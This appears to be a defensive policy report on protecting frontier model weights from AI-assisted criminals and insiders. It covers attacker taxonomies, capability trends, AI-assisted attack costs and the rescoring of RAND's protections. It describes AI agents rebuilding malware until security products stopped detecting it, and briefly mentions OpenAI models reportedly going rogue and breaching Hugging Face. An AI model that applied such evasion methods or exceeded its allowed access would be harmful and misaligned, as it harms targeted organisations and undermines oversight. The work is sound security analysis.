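| Skill | Experienced security professionals | Much less | Professionals in hacking, spying and physical operations | Yes for hacking, less for the rest |
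| Labour | Ten people | Usually one | 100 people | Yes |
| Time | Several months | No figure | A year | Yes, by fitting more work into each month |
| Money | Up to $1 million | Much less | Up to $10 million | Indirectly, where agents replace paid staff |
| Equipment | Major attack infrastructure | Little | Vast infrastructure | Partly, for software tools |
| Prior access | None | Substantial, such as a senior researcher's | At least OC3's, because each class includes those below it | Little |
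| Legal cover and state powers | None listed | None listed | Legal cover, interception of communications | Hardly at all |

The largest gap that AI can narrow is in labour, and the effect on money depends on what it costs to run the agents.

The money row doesn't show what an attacker already owns. RAND points out that a state builds an attack capability once and can use it many times, so each further operation costs it far less than the capability did. A gang with $10 million would still have to buy or build what an intelligence service already has. A profile should therefore list money and existing equipment separately, even though money can buy equipment.

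### A taxonomy from 2026

Zhang's paper, which began as a master's project at Tsinghua University, is a recent attempt to standardise such profiles. Its main audience is developers of open-weight models, which anybody can download. Before release, these developers test whether a model would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, and the result depends heavily on who that person is. Among the twelve policies that Zhang surveyed, Magic's describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others refer to a "well-resourced" or "low-skilled" actor without elaborating, and those from Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker.

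Zhang's taxonomy has six attributes, each with four or five tiers. Technical sophistication means skill with AI models, from typing prompts to altering a model's weights. Prior domain knowledge is expertise in the field of harm, such as virology or hacking. Organisational capacity runs from a lone actor to an institution of 100 or more people that keeps its knowledge when members leave. Operational infrastructure ranges from public resources to large, purpose-built facilities. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million and draw on the costs of real attacks. The time tiers run from less than a day to more than six months, and Zhang included the very short ones partly because AI may shorten attacks.

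The most useful step is to separate skill with AI from knowledge of the field, because AI can make up for a lack of field knowledge but not for a lack of AI skill. Zhang describes two attackers that a policy might class together as "moderately capable". One is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone for months, with access to a university laboratory and almost no money. The other is a criminal group of five that has tools, funds and AI skills but knows little about its target and wants to be paid within a week. The researcher would use a model mainly to plan, while the criminals would use it to learn about the target. A test designed around one of these attackers could miss the danger from the other.

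The tiers are not easy to apply. In a worked example, Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces, which matches the lowest tier of technical sophistication. Yet Zhang assigns the second tier, which is for people who run models on their own systems. If the taxonomy's designer can be off by a tier in this example, two companies could easily disagree about a real attacker.

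For protecting weights, the taxonomy also needs separate rows for legal cover, which it omits, and for an insider's position, which it treats as a kind of infrastructure, alongside university laboratories and regulated materials. Zhang's design allows rows to be added. These gaps are a minor criticism, since Zhang is writing about people who misuse a model, who may not be the people who steal it.

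### What a profile makes harder

Zhang's six attributes allow 12,500 different profiles (five have five tiers each and the sixth has four), and a developer can't maintain that many sets of protections. Someone has to reduce the profile to a single tier, which always loses information. The Common Criteria adds up points, which treats a long wait and difficult access as interchangeable, and RAND assumes that all of an attacker's attributes rise together.

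A better answer is to define each tier by two or three reference attackers and require the system to stop each of them. RAND in effect does this at SL3, where it combines the measures needed against outside groups with those needed against insiders. If AI produces a new kind of attacker, such as a small group with a state's hacking skill but none of its other powers, the maintainer can add it to the tier as a third reference attacker and keep the other two, and developers would still have only five levels to choose from.

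Policymakers have good reason to want attackers named. Intelligence agencies track particular groups, and a minister can more easily ask whether a company is safe from ransomware gangs than whether it is safe from a set of tier numbers. Somebody therefore has to keep a list of which real attackers currently fit each profile. Using names in that list does no harm, provided the list has a date and doesn't serve as the definition. RAND's experience suggests also keeping names out of the profile titles, because people remember titles.

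Leaving out intent is a more serious problem. A profile shows who could steal a model but not who would want to, and a company that prepared for every capable attacker would spend a great deal defending against those with no interest in its model. But the resource figures already partly reflect intent. RAND's figures for money and time describe what an attacker commits to one operation, and a state that spends $1 billion on a theft obviously wants the result. RAND's feasibility scores also account for whether an attacker would be willing to use a method, given its cost and risk.

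Developers should consider attackers' intent when deciding which tier a model needs, and NIST's separate scales would help with that decision. Once they have chosen the tier, they shouldn't use intent to decide which attackers are in scope. Motives can change quickly, and AI makes a lack of motive a weaker protection because people need less motive to attempt an attack that takes little effort.

### Wording for a clause

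The clause below turns OC3 into a requirement. The figures for the outside group are RAND's, with "several months" set at six. RAND gives no budget for the insider, so the $10,000 is a placeholder.

> The developer must be able to prevent each of these attackers from stealing the model's weights: (a) an outside group of ten experienced security professionals with six months, $1 million for the operation, attack servers and tools already in place, and no initial access to the developer's systems; and (b) one employee or contractor, acting alone, with the widest access that any one person holds, ordinary technical skill and $10,000. Each attacker also has the most capable AI tools that someone with these resources could buy, download or steal at the date of assessment, and the developer must assume that the tools' safety restrictions do not work. The number of people does not limit the number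 of AI agents, but the cost of running the agents counts towards the budget. The developer need not defend at this level against an operation that depends on state powers, such as intercepting communications networks, but shelter from arrest does not by itself put an attacker out of scope. Any other attacker whose operation stays within these limits is in scope, whatever its name or motive. The annex gives a dated list of current examples. If an example conflicts with the terms above, those terms prevail.

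RAND's definition doesn't say whether the attackers have current tools, so paragraph 2 specifies that they do. A drafter who prefers a fixed tier can instead name a set of tools and a date there. Paragraph 3 needs its second sentence because many gangs operate from countries that won't prosecute them. Without it, a developer could argue that such a gang has legal cover and so belongs to a higher tier.

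Under this wording, the twenty gangs that learned to build zero-day chains with AI are in scope as long as they stay within the budget and don't rely on state powers. Nobody has to count them or decide whether their skill amounts to "state-level resourcing". But a gang with $3 million is out of scope, and Conti may have been one. If the policy's owner wants to stop gangs of that size, they have to raise the figure in paragraph 1.

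## Measuring how far AI has raised criminal attackers

Under the clause, an assessor assumes that each attacker has the best AI tools it could obtain with its resources at the date of assessment. The assessor therefore has to know how much those tools add to an attacker's capacity. The evidence comes from tests of models, the cost of running attacks with them, criminals whom AI companies have caught, and risk models meant to convert test results into estimates of harm.

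### Tests of what models can do

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures models by the length of the hacking tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models of late 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

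In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The 4.7-month figure is fairly robust, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. METR's results for general software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

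AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over time. Attackers have no such limit, and AISI has found that models get further through simulated networks when they have more tokens to spend. The published task lengths therefore understate what an attacker could do. But without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a length.

Even with the cap, the hardest tasks no longer separate the best models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and once AISI removed the cap, it solved the sixth every time too. Both models can evidently do a long day's expert work on tasks of this kind, but the test can't measure how much more they could do. An assessor can use AISI's trend up to early 2026 and should treat later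 results as the minimum the models can do.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gets around this problem by combining about fifteen sets of tests, some of them harder, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The index mostly measures exploit development, or writing code that takes advantage of a flaw.

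Epoch AI is less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations with access to it were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for such searches, so the rise may reflect more searching rather than a better model. In curl, a heavily audited free software project, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

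If exploit development gets faster, a protection that depends on installing fixes before anyone can write an attack becomes weaker. SL3's two independent layers depend more on zero-days being scarce, and to assess that scarcity, the assessor needs the figure that Epoch AI could not settle.

Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, disputes that there was a jump. Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told the US Congress that the newest models were following a long-standing trend. That testimony relies partly on scores for general software engineering, while Epoch AI looked at exploits, so both could be right. The disagreement matters little for a tier that still assumes the attackers of 2024, because the trend alone has made models far more capable than they were then.

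A newer result bears on zero-days more directly. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a test by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers, in which models attack real phones, databases and other current products. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra found and exploited several zero-days, including one in a widely used database. It solved none of the challenges in the top difficulty band, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. (OpenAI's own account of Astra breaking a hardened browser goes further.)

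These tests have no defenders who notice an attack and respond. In AISI's tests, the model also starts with access to the simulated company networks. Mythos Preview took over one such network in six of ten attempts and another in three of ten.

Some evidence comes from real networks. Euronews (2025) describes a trial in which ARTEMIS, an AI agent from Stanford University, searched the university's network of about 8,000 devices alongside ten human testers. It found nine flaws and outperformed nine of the ten people. However, it had permission to search the network, and finding flaws is easier than stealing something unnoticed. The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026) covers a real intrusion, the breach of Hugging Face. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that test results and expert assessments had led Epoch AI to expect that models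 could do this. So in that case the tests had correctly indicated what the models could do, although the models belonged to a leading developer and not to a gang.

### How much labour $1 million buys

A criminal must also be able to afford the attack. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* calculates an expected cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. One leading model solved a challenge about misused cryptography in only 1.7% of attempts. But each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. In a second challenge, the model had to exploit a recently published flaw and move between machines. It succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, or $965 per success.

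These prices give a rough idea of how much skilled labour an OC3 group can now buy. The ten members' own work over six months comes to five person-years of 2,000 hours each. I assume that they work for a share of the proceeds, so the group can spend its whole $1 million budget on AI agents. Irregular does not give the time a professional would need for each challenge, so the table shows results for two assumed times, an eight-hour day and a 40-hour week.

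| Challenge | Cost per success | Successes for $1 million | Person-years, at a day each | Person-years, at a week each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | $224 | About 4,460 | 18 | 89 |
| Published flaw and movement between machines | $965 | About 1,040 | 4 | 21 |

Adding the members' own five person-years gives the group between 9 and 94 person-years of labour. At the low end, agents nearly double the group's labour. At the high end, they bring it close to the 100 person-years that a state team had for an OC4 operation in 2024.

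But a state can buy agents too, and OC4's budget is ten times OC3's. If both spend their whole budgets on agents, OC4's labour advantage over OC3 falls from 20 times to between 10 and 16 times. The remaining advantage doesn't help a company at SL3, because its protections have to hold against whatever the gang can do.

Later evidence suggests lower prices. Sperisen and colleagues paid less than $20 in total for AI agents to solve a set of exercises that people had been allowed eight hours to complete. At that rate, $1 million buys 200 person-years of professional work if a professional would need the full eight hours, or 50 if a professional would need only two. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* found that agents solved nine of ten website break-in challenges for under $10 per success. Most of the challenges were based on real flaws that had earned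 bounties of $2,000 to $27,500. Bounties reflect what finding a flaw is worth to the company paying as well as the work involved, so comparing them with the agents' costs exaggerates the saving.

All these calculations assume that failed attempts cost only money. At a success rate of 1.7%, there are about 58 failures for each success. A gang can tolerate those failures while it studies a copy of the target's software and tests attack code in private on its own machines. Inside a developer's monitored network, a few failures might expose it. Irregular says that its measure suits attackers who can retry freely, but not operations against one live target where detection has serious consequences. Theft of weights is usually such an operation. The person-years in the table therefore measure preparation, and an assessor shouldn't count them as time inside the network.

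The sums also omit the cost of building the agent and adapting it to the target. But prices fall quickly. Irregular suggests a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, so any cost figure in a requirement needs a date.

### Criminals caught using AI

Guru and colleagues based their finding about skill and risk on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and scored the account's risk from 0 to 100, according to who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

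A user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score and accounted for about 8% of its variation. The number of techniques was an equally poor guide. The median account used 16, a number that Guru and colleagues think might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation five years earlier.

Most of the help came before the break-in. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, mainly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means getting from the first compromised machine to others. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. An outsider who wants a model's weights will probably need lateral movement, because the weights are rarely on a machine that can be reached directly from outside.

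The sample excludes attackers Anthropic did not catch, those who used another company's model, and those who ran an open-weight model on their own hardware. Guru and colleagues also kept only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their score measures how worrying a case is, not whether the attack worked. The study shows what attackers ask a model to do, but it has no comparison group of criminals working without AI, so it can't show how much more AI helps them achieve.

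Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives more detail about attackers' results. It describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to leak it. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. In one intrusion, the attacker used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

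A criminal group copied more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, so size alone would not necessarily protect a leading model's weights from such a group.

The affiliates also stole victims' keys to AI services and used them to run their own attacks, in one case for about three weeks. A gang that does this can use far more AI than its budget would buy. The clause in the previous section counts the cost of running agents towards the attacker's $1 million. It should add that stolen computing is valued at what the gang paid for it. Otherwise, a developer could argue that a gang with enough stolen keys has exceeded the budget and is out of scope.

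Anthropic concludes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Its cases include a lone hacktivist, loosely connected criminals and a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, whose agents rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it. All of them ran campaigns against many victims, and Anthropic says these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

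That judgement doesn't rest on a measured baseline. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and ShinyHunters had a record of large thefts. The cases establish that some criminals now run operations that an investigator could mistake for a state's, but not how many criminals can do so.

Even the weaker conclusion is a problem for Anthropic's ASL-3 documents, which put hacktivists in scope and APT-level attackers out of scope. The September report describes AI turning low-level hacktivists into "advanced persistent threats", who are in scope as hacktivists but out of scope because of their skill.

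As of early December 2026, no public case shows AI-assisted criminals stealing the weights of a frontier model. The closest case in Anthropic's report is GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that had previously broken into hotel booking platforms. It attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The group wanted to use the model, and Anthropic does not say the group tried to copy the weights. Still, developers can no longer assume that financially motivated criminals have no interest in frontier models.

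### Risk models

Neither tests nor case studies show how much more harm to expect from each class of attacker. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to estimate this increase for nine kinds of attack, labelled with RAND's attacker classes. For each kind, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks in two public sets of hacking exercises.

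With the models of October 2025, the volume of attacks (attackers multiplied by attempts) rose most for OC1 phishing and OC2 data breaches. Each attempt at an OC2 data breach was no more likely to succeed.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* explains why quantity matters. Most organisations have relied on "attacker scarcity", where skilled attackers are too few to bother with them. This has never protected a leading AI developer much, because it is an obvious target. Its smaller suppliers have had more of this protection, and the ShinyHunters affiliates reached many of their victims through suppliers.

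For OC5 espionage, the estimated volume and total risk both fell. This is weaker evidence of tier compression, with AI helping amateurs and hindering elite teams, than it appears, because human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, OC3 ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight, including espionage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would cause friction for an OC5 team. That may have been true in October 2025, but it is a poor guide to later models.

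The fall is also partly a product of the arithmetic. The simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline estimates. For quantities such as the number of attacks, Murray and colleagues take the mean as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

In an invented example, the baseline ranges from 1 to 30 attacks, with 2 the most likely number and a mean of 6.5. If a simulated expert keeps 2 as the most likely number but narrows the range to between 1 and 4, the mean falls by two thirds, to about 2.2.

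Across the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found no consistent relation between an attacker's class and how much AI helped. Their study therefore doesn't support tier compression, but it is too uncertain to be strong evidence against it. Human experts and simulated experts both estimated one of the scenarios, and the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

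The study's inputs are also out of date. Its "state of the art" model solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two sets of exercises it used. Meserole notes that Mythos Preview has since completed all of them. The study also estimated the risks from a model that can reliably do every task in both sets. Those estimates are significantly higher, and they are probably now closer to the truth.

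GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* starts from an assumed capability instead of a test score. It concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite exploits, which spread without any action by the user, worms built on those exploits could plausibly add billions of dollars a year in damage. An assessor still has to find out whether attackers have become that capable.

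### Reasons for doubt

A sceptic can accept most of these numbers and still doubt that AI has made criminals much more dangerous to a well-defended company. The best experiment on people, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), found little effect. It randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI and asked everyone to carry out three complete attacks. Most differences between the groups were too small to be statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. Agents can also fail in simple ways. In a real investigation by Wiz Research and Irregular, an agent spent an hour and about 500 actions pursuing an elaborate theory, while a person found the cause, an exposed page with a default password, in about five minutes. The most alarming case studies come from a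 company that sells AI, and few of the users it banned had a model working its way through a victim's network. Defenders also have AI, and nobody has publicly documented a theft of frontier weights by such criminals.

Some of the sceptic's evidence is out of date, because participants in the trial used the chatbots of 2025. When Sperisen and colleagues gave the same exercises to agents in April 2026, the agents solved each one in under an hour. The lack of reported thefts is also weak evidence, since a thief has good reason to keep quiet. The sceptic has a stronger case about defended networks, because neither the exercises nor AISI's simulations included anyone trying to stop the attack. An assessor who updates OC3 today should therefore raise it most for work that a gang can do on its own machines, such as finding flaws in the developer's software and writing code to exploit them. For work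 inside a monitored network, the ShinyHunters cases justify a smaller increase, mainly in speed.

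## Rescoring attack methods and moving protections between levels

Once an assessor concludes that criminals are more capable, someone has to decide which protections SL3 now needs. RAND used its feasibility scores to help assign each protection to a level, so an assessor who updates the scores can see which protections should move to a lower level. This method suits tiers that follow actors, because under fixed tiers the criminals move to a higher class and the scores don't change.

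### How a score puts a measure on a list

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives each of its 38 attack methods five scores, one per class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single attacker has up to a 20% chance of success against a single target, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain.

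The chance that an attacker successfully uses a method depends on whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to, given the cost and risk. AI agents make weaknesses easier to exploit and attacks cheaper, so attackers are more willing to try. Defenders can also use agents to find and remove weaknesses, so some scores may fall.

RAND puts each measure in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack method it counters. For example, getting a spy hired scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so measures against it start at SL4. If AI raised the OC3 score to 2, those measures would move to SL3. RAND also adjusted the lists in consultation with experts, partly because some measures depend on others and partly because a system needs several layers of protection in case one fails.

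RAND counts eight methods that score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. Its published scores actually show nine, or eight without military takeover, which scores above 1 only for OC5. The others are armed break-ins, getting past physical access controls, breaking into protected hardware, planting backdoors in security products, exerting leverage over the organisation, getting a spy hired, side-channel attacks and model extraction. (Model extraction means reconstructing a model from its answers.)

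AI seems most likely to help criminals with the last three. It doesn't give a gang weapons or influence over the company that makes a security product. So under a strict reading of the rule, few measures would move from SL4 to SL3 even if criminals became far better hackers.

### Five methods rescored

The new scores below are illustrations, not estimates. The pairings of methods with measures are also illustrative, because RAND didn't use a formula to build its lists.

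| Attack method | RAND's scores, OC1 to OC5 | Illustrative change | Measure | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | OC1 rises to 2 | Programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws | Moves from SL2 to SL1 |
| Flaws in the code that controls access | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | OC2 rises to 2 | Minimal, simple code around the weights | Moves from SL3 to SL2 |
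| Side-channel attacks | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | OC3 rises to 2 | Shielding against eavesdropping and simple attacks on emissions | Moves from SL4 to SL3 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 | OC3 rises to 4 | Four independent security layers | Stays at SL4 |
| Armed break-in | 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 | None | Extra guards | Stays at SL4 |

Sperisen and colleagues found that agents put hacking within reach of novices, which makes a higher OC1 score for zero-days plausible. But a prepared exercise like theirs is easier than finding a new flaw in a real product, so raising the score to 2 remains a guess.

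The change to access-control code would have larger practical effects. Google DeepMind recommends a version of SL2 for models that could help with weapons. If lone professionals can now find flaws in access-control code, those models need the narrow interface that RAND reserves for SL3.

A side-channel attack obtains secrets from a computer's physical behaviour, such as its radio emissions or response time. AI might be good at interpreting faint signals, and RAND's evidence includes a 2023 paper that applied deep learning to the sound of typing. But a gang still has to get a sensor near the machines to pick up emissions, which is a reason to raise the score by only one point.

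The fourth row shows a flaw in the rule. OC3 already scored above 1 for zero-days at scale, so raising its score to 4 moves no protections between levels, even though this change matters most for SL3. RAND explains that defending against an attacker with 50 zero-days is very different from defending against one with two, because an attacker with many can defeat software monitoring and a modest number of layers. If gangs now have as many zero-days as a state, SL3 needs SL4's four layers.

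An assessor can fix this with a second rule. Whenever a class reaches the 2024 score of the class above it, the assessor reviews every measure that RAND justified by the higher class's ability. In the example, OC3 reaches 4, OC4's 2024 score, so the assessor reviews the four layers.

The method's definition should also cover any attacker with many zero-days, however it got them. By "direct access", RAND meant that a state learns of flaws before a fix is available, through laws that require people to report them or by spying on researchers. A gang whose AI agents find 50 flaws holds the same stock without such access. RAND marked seven methods as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering (tricking staff) and attacks on machine-learning software, but neither of the zero-day methods.

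AI does little to make an armed break-in easier. It might help a gang plan the route, but people still have to enter the building and get out with the equipment. A score of 1 doesn't mean criminals never try one, since RAND's sources include a 2007 news report of masked thieves storming a Chicago data centre.

### Protections that lose value

The rule determines which level a measure belongs in, but not whether the measure still works. Some measures work mainly by making attacks take more time or skilled labour, and AI reduces the amount of both that attackers need.

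Signature-based detection, for example, recognises known malware by a signature, a distinctive pattern in its code. Once a signature is in use, attackers have to rewrite their tools, which used to take skilled people a lot of time.

Anthropic describes how GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, automated this work. The group's toolkit included two families of Windows malware, tools for attacking phones and a program that stole passwords from browsers. AI agents monitored whether security products detected any of it. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until no product detected it. The new version then went onto disposable servers, ready for use. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. The group also designed some of its malware to block security updates on the victim's machine, so that new signatures would not arrive.

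Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden of this contest back onto defenders, although it says only that capable attackers can "at least in theory" outpace new detections. GTG-20006 is also a state group, so the case doesn't prove that an OC3 gang could do the same. But Anthropic notes that public tools such as PentAGI now give anyone much of the software needed to run attacks with agents.

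The agents could keep improving the malware because they could test it against known security products. Detection rules that a developer keeps private would be harder to test against. Rules based on behaviour should also last longer. An account that suddenly reads most of a model's weights is suspicious even if the malware is new, and rewriting the malware doesn't reduce the amount of data it has to copy.

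Slow patching has a similar problem. Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the software before and after a published fix, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. RAND noted in 2024 that attackers exploited many flaws in one type of remote-access software within days of a fix. At SL1, RAND allows two weeks for updates to company devices, or a month in difficult cases. At SL2, it allows seven days for personal devices and 21 for production systems. Agents can speed up the work of turning a fix into an attack, and Anthropic lists racing to exploit newly patched flaws among criminals' methods. Attacks on outdated software already score at least 3 for every class, so rescoring can't move the patching measure to a lower level, and the assessor has to shorten the deadlines instead.

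Faster attacks leave security staff less time to read an alert, decide whether it is real and shut the intruder out. In one breach of a software company, Anthropic found that the attackers went from first access to bulk theft in hours. An SL1 security team may be a single person, who presumably can't respond at all hours. SL2 requires qualified staff to be available at all times, but a person who needs an hour to investigate is still too slow to stop an attack that takes less. Automatically suspending suspicious accounts is faster, but it sometimes locks out a researcher who has done nothing wrong.

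Obscurity protects a system when attackers aren't willing to put in the effort to learn how it works. Anthropic reports that AI makes unusual configurations easy to understand and exploit, and the company no longer considers obscurity a viable defence. This applies to systems that an attacker can see and study. An attack that depends on a confidential design document still requires someone to steal the document.

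### Protections that hold up better

Other measures remove something an attacker needs, such as a connection or a second person's consent. Greater speed or skill can't easily replace these.

A limit on outgoing data delays the copying of the weights by the same amount however skilled the attacker is. RAND's experts argued about this measure more heatedly than about most others. Some considered it extremely useful and not very burdensome, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both views make sense in different settings. With a cap of one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte of weights would take days, but the cap would still allow about 250,000 tokens of text a second, at roughly four bytes each. The same cap would seriously hinder researchers who need to move large files. It also has to cover every exit, because an attacker could split the copy among several.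 Compressing the weights would shorten the delay.

RAND's hardware-enforced limit belongs to SL4, but Anthropic already includes controls on outgoing bandwidth among its ASL-3 measures against criminals and other non-state attackers.

Isolation removes the connection that a remote agent needs to send commands and receive data. RAND scores digital access to isolated networks at 2 for OC3 and OC4, and at 4 for OC5. An attacker usually has to get somebody to carry an infected device inside, and AI can help deceive that person but can't carry the device. The main limitation is that a model serving customers online can't be fully isolated. Even at SL5, RAND makes an exception for weights in production use.

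Attacks on extra, less secure copies of the weights score 3 for OC3 and 5 for OC4. AI agents make it easy to search an entire network for a copy that a researcher forgot about. Keeping few copies still protects against this because it leaves less to find.

A narrow interface leaves attackers little code to search. It also gives defenders a realistic chance of finding the flaws first, because they can direct their own agents at the same code. Defenders have much less chance of checking all the software a large company uses.

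Requiring two people to approve a request slows an attack, because an AI agent that takes over one employee's account within seconds still has to wait for a colleague to approve. If an attacker had a 30% chance of deceiving each person (an invented figure) and the two judged independently, the chance of deceiving both would be 9%. But one convincing forgery could fool them both, so the second person should check the request through a separate channel.

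All these protections depend on software or hardware that may have flaws. An attacker with a zero-day in the approval system can bypass approval. Likewise, a company that adopts SL4's rate limit at SL3 but enforces it in software instead of hardware gets only part of the benefit.

### How far to trust a new score

RAND's scores are rounded summaries of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. A small change of opinion can therefore move an expensive protection to a different level. Suppose five experts score a method 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2. The average is 1.4, which rounds to 1. If one expert changes a 1 to a 2, the average becomes 1.6, which rounds to 2, and the protection moves down a level. Publishing the spread of scores would show when this has happened.

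In the RAND follow-up on research ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a different method. They asked experts to judge whether each attack was feasible, yes or no, then converted the totals to a five-point scale. The resulting score reflects how many experts think an attack is feasible, not its chance of success, so an assessor can't treat a difference between the two studies' scores as evidence that attackers have changed. The later study also adds a useful "gap score" that compares the attackers' ability with the strength of the protection. Assessors can use it to see that a measure has weakened even when it is on the right list.

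Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held their workshop in May 2025 and published their report in July 2026. Sperisen and colleagues tested the AI available in April 2026, so agents had improved considerably before the new scores were published.

RAND's experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and more about hacking than about physical attacks or spying. This favours rescoring OC3 hackers. But anyone who says a gang has reached OC4's level is comparing it with a score the experts disputed. One of the two methods they disagreed about most was direct access to zero-days at scale, which is probably where AI matters most. The value of a measure moved from SL4 to SL3 also remains in dispute.

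Another problem is that each score covers a single method, while a real theft usually combines several. RAND accounted for these combinations only indirectly, through the experts' advice on the levels. Suppose a theft takes four steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If AI raises the chance for each step to 70%, the whole attack succeeds about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), almost four times as often. Yet each step's score rises by only one point, from 3 to 4, and no protections move under the rule. A score for the complete attack would have risen from 1 to 2. Assessors should therefore score a few complete routes to the weights as well as the separate methods.

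Scores can also stay the same while the danger grows, because AI lets attackers make more attempts. RAND notes that the chance that at least one succeeds rises with their number, but its scores don't include this. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

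| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

Every row has a score of 1, which RAND describes as "likely infeasible", but in every row, 20 attempts are more likely than not to produce at least one success. The attempts could come from one gang trying repeatedly or from 20 gangs trying once each, and one theft is enough to lose the weights for good.

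The formula exaggerates the danger when attempts fail for the same reason. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of containing a certain flaw and, if the flaw exists, each attempt to exploit it succeeds half the time. A single attempt then has a 10% chance of success. The formula gives 88% for 20 attempts, but the true figure can't exceed 20%, because nobody can exploit a flaw that isn't there. Failed attempts may also alert the defenders. But developers change their software constantly, and each change can introduce a new flaw.

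An assessor who rescores a method should estimate the number of attempts while the model is worth stealing, and how far those attempts depend on the same weakness. The rule can then use the chance of at least one success instead of the chance per attempt. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, five independent attempts pass the 20% threshold and move the measure down a level.

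## Reassessing insiders who have AI assistance

AI gives the gangs in OC3 more skilled labour. RAND's definition of OC3 also includes insiders, such as a senior researcher, who already have the access that a gang must work to obtain but lack its skill and money.

The definition is based on the assumption that people with access usually can't get past technical controls. This was fair in 2024, since a researcher may be brilliant at training models and have no idea how the company's storage system checks permissions. But an AI agent can now supply that kind of knowledge.

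| | Little skill at attacking systems | Much skill at attacking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Little access | Amateurs (OC1) | The outside group in OC3 |
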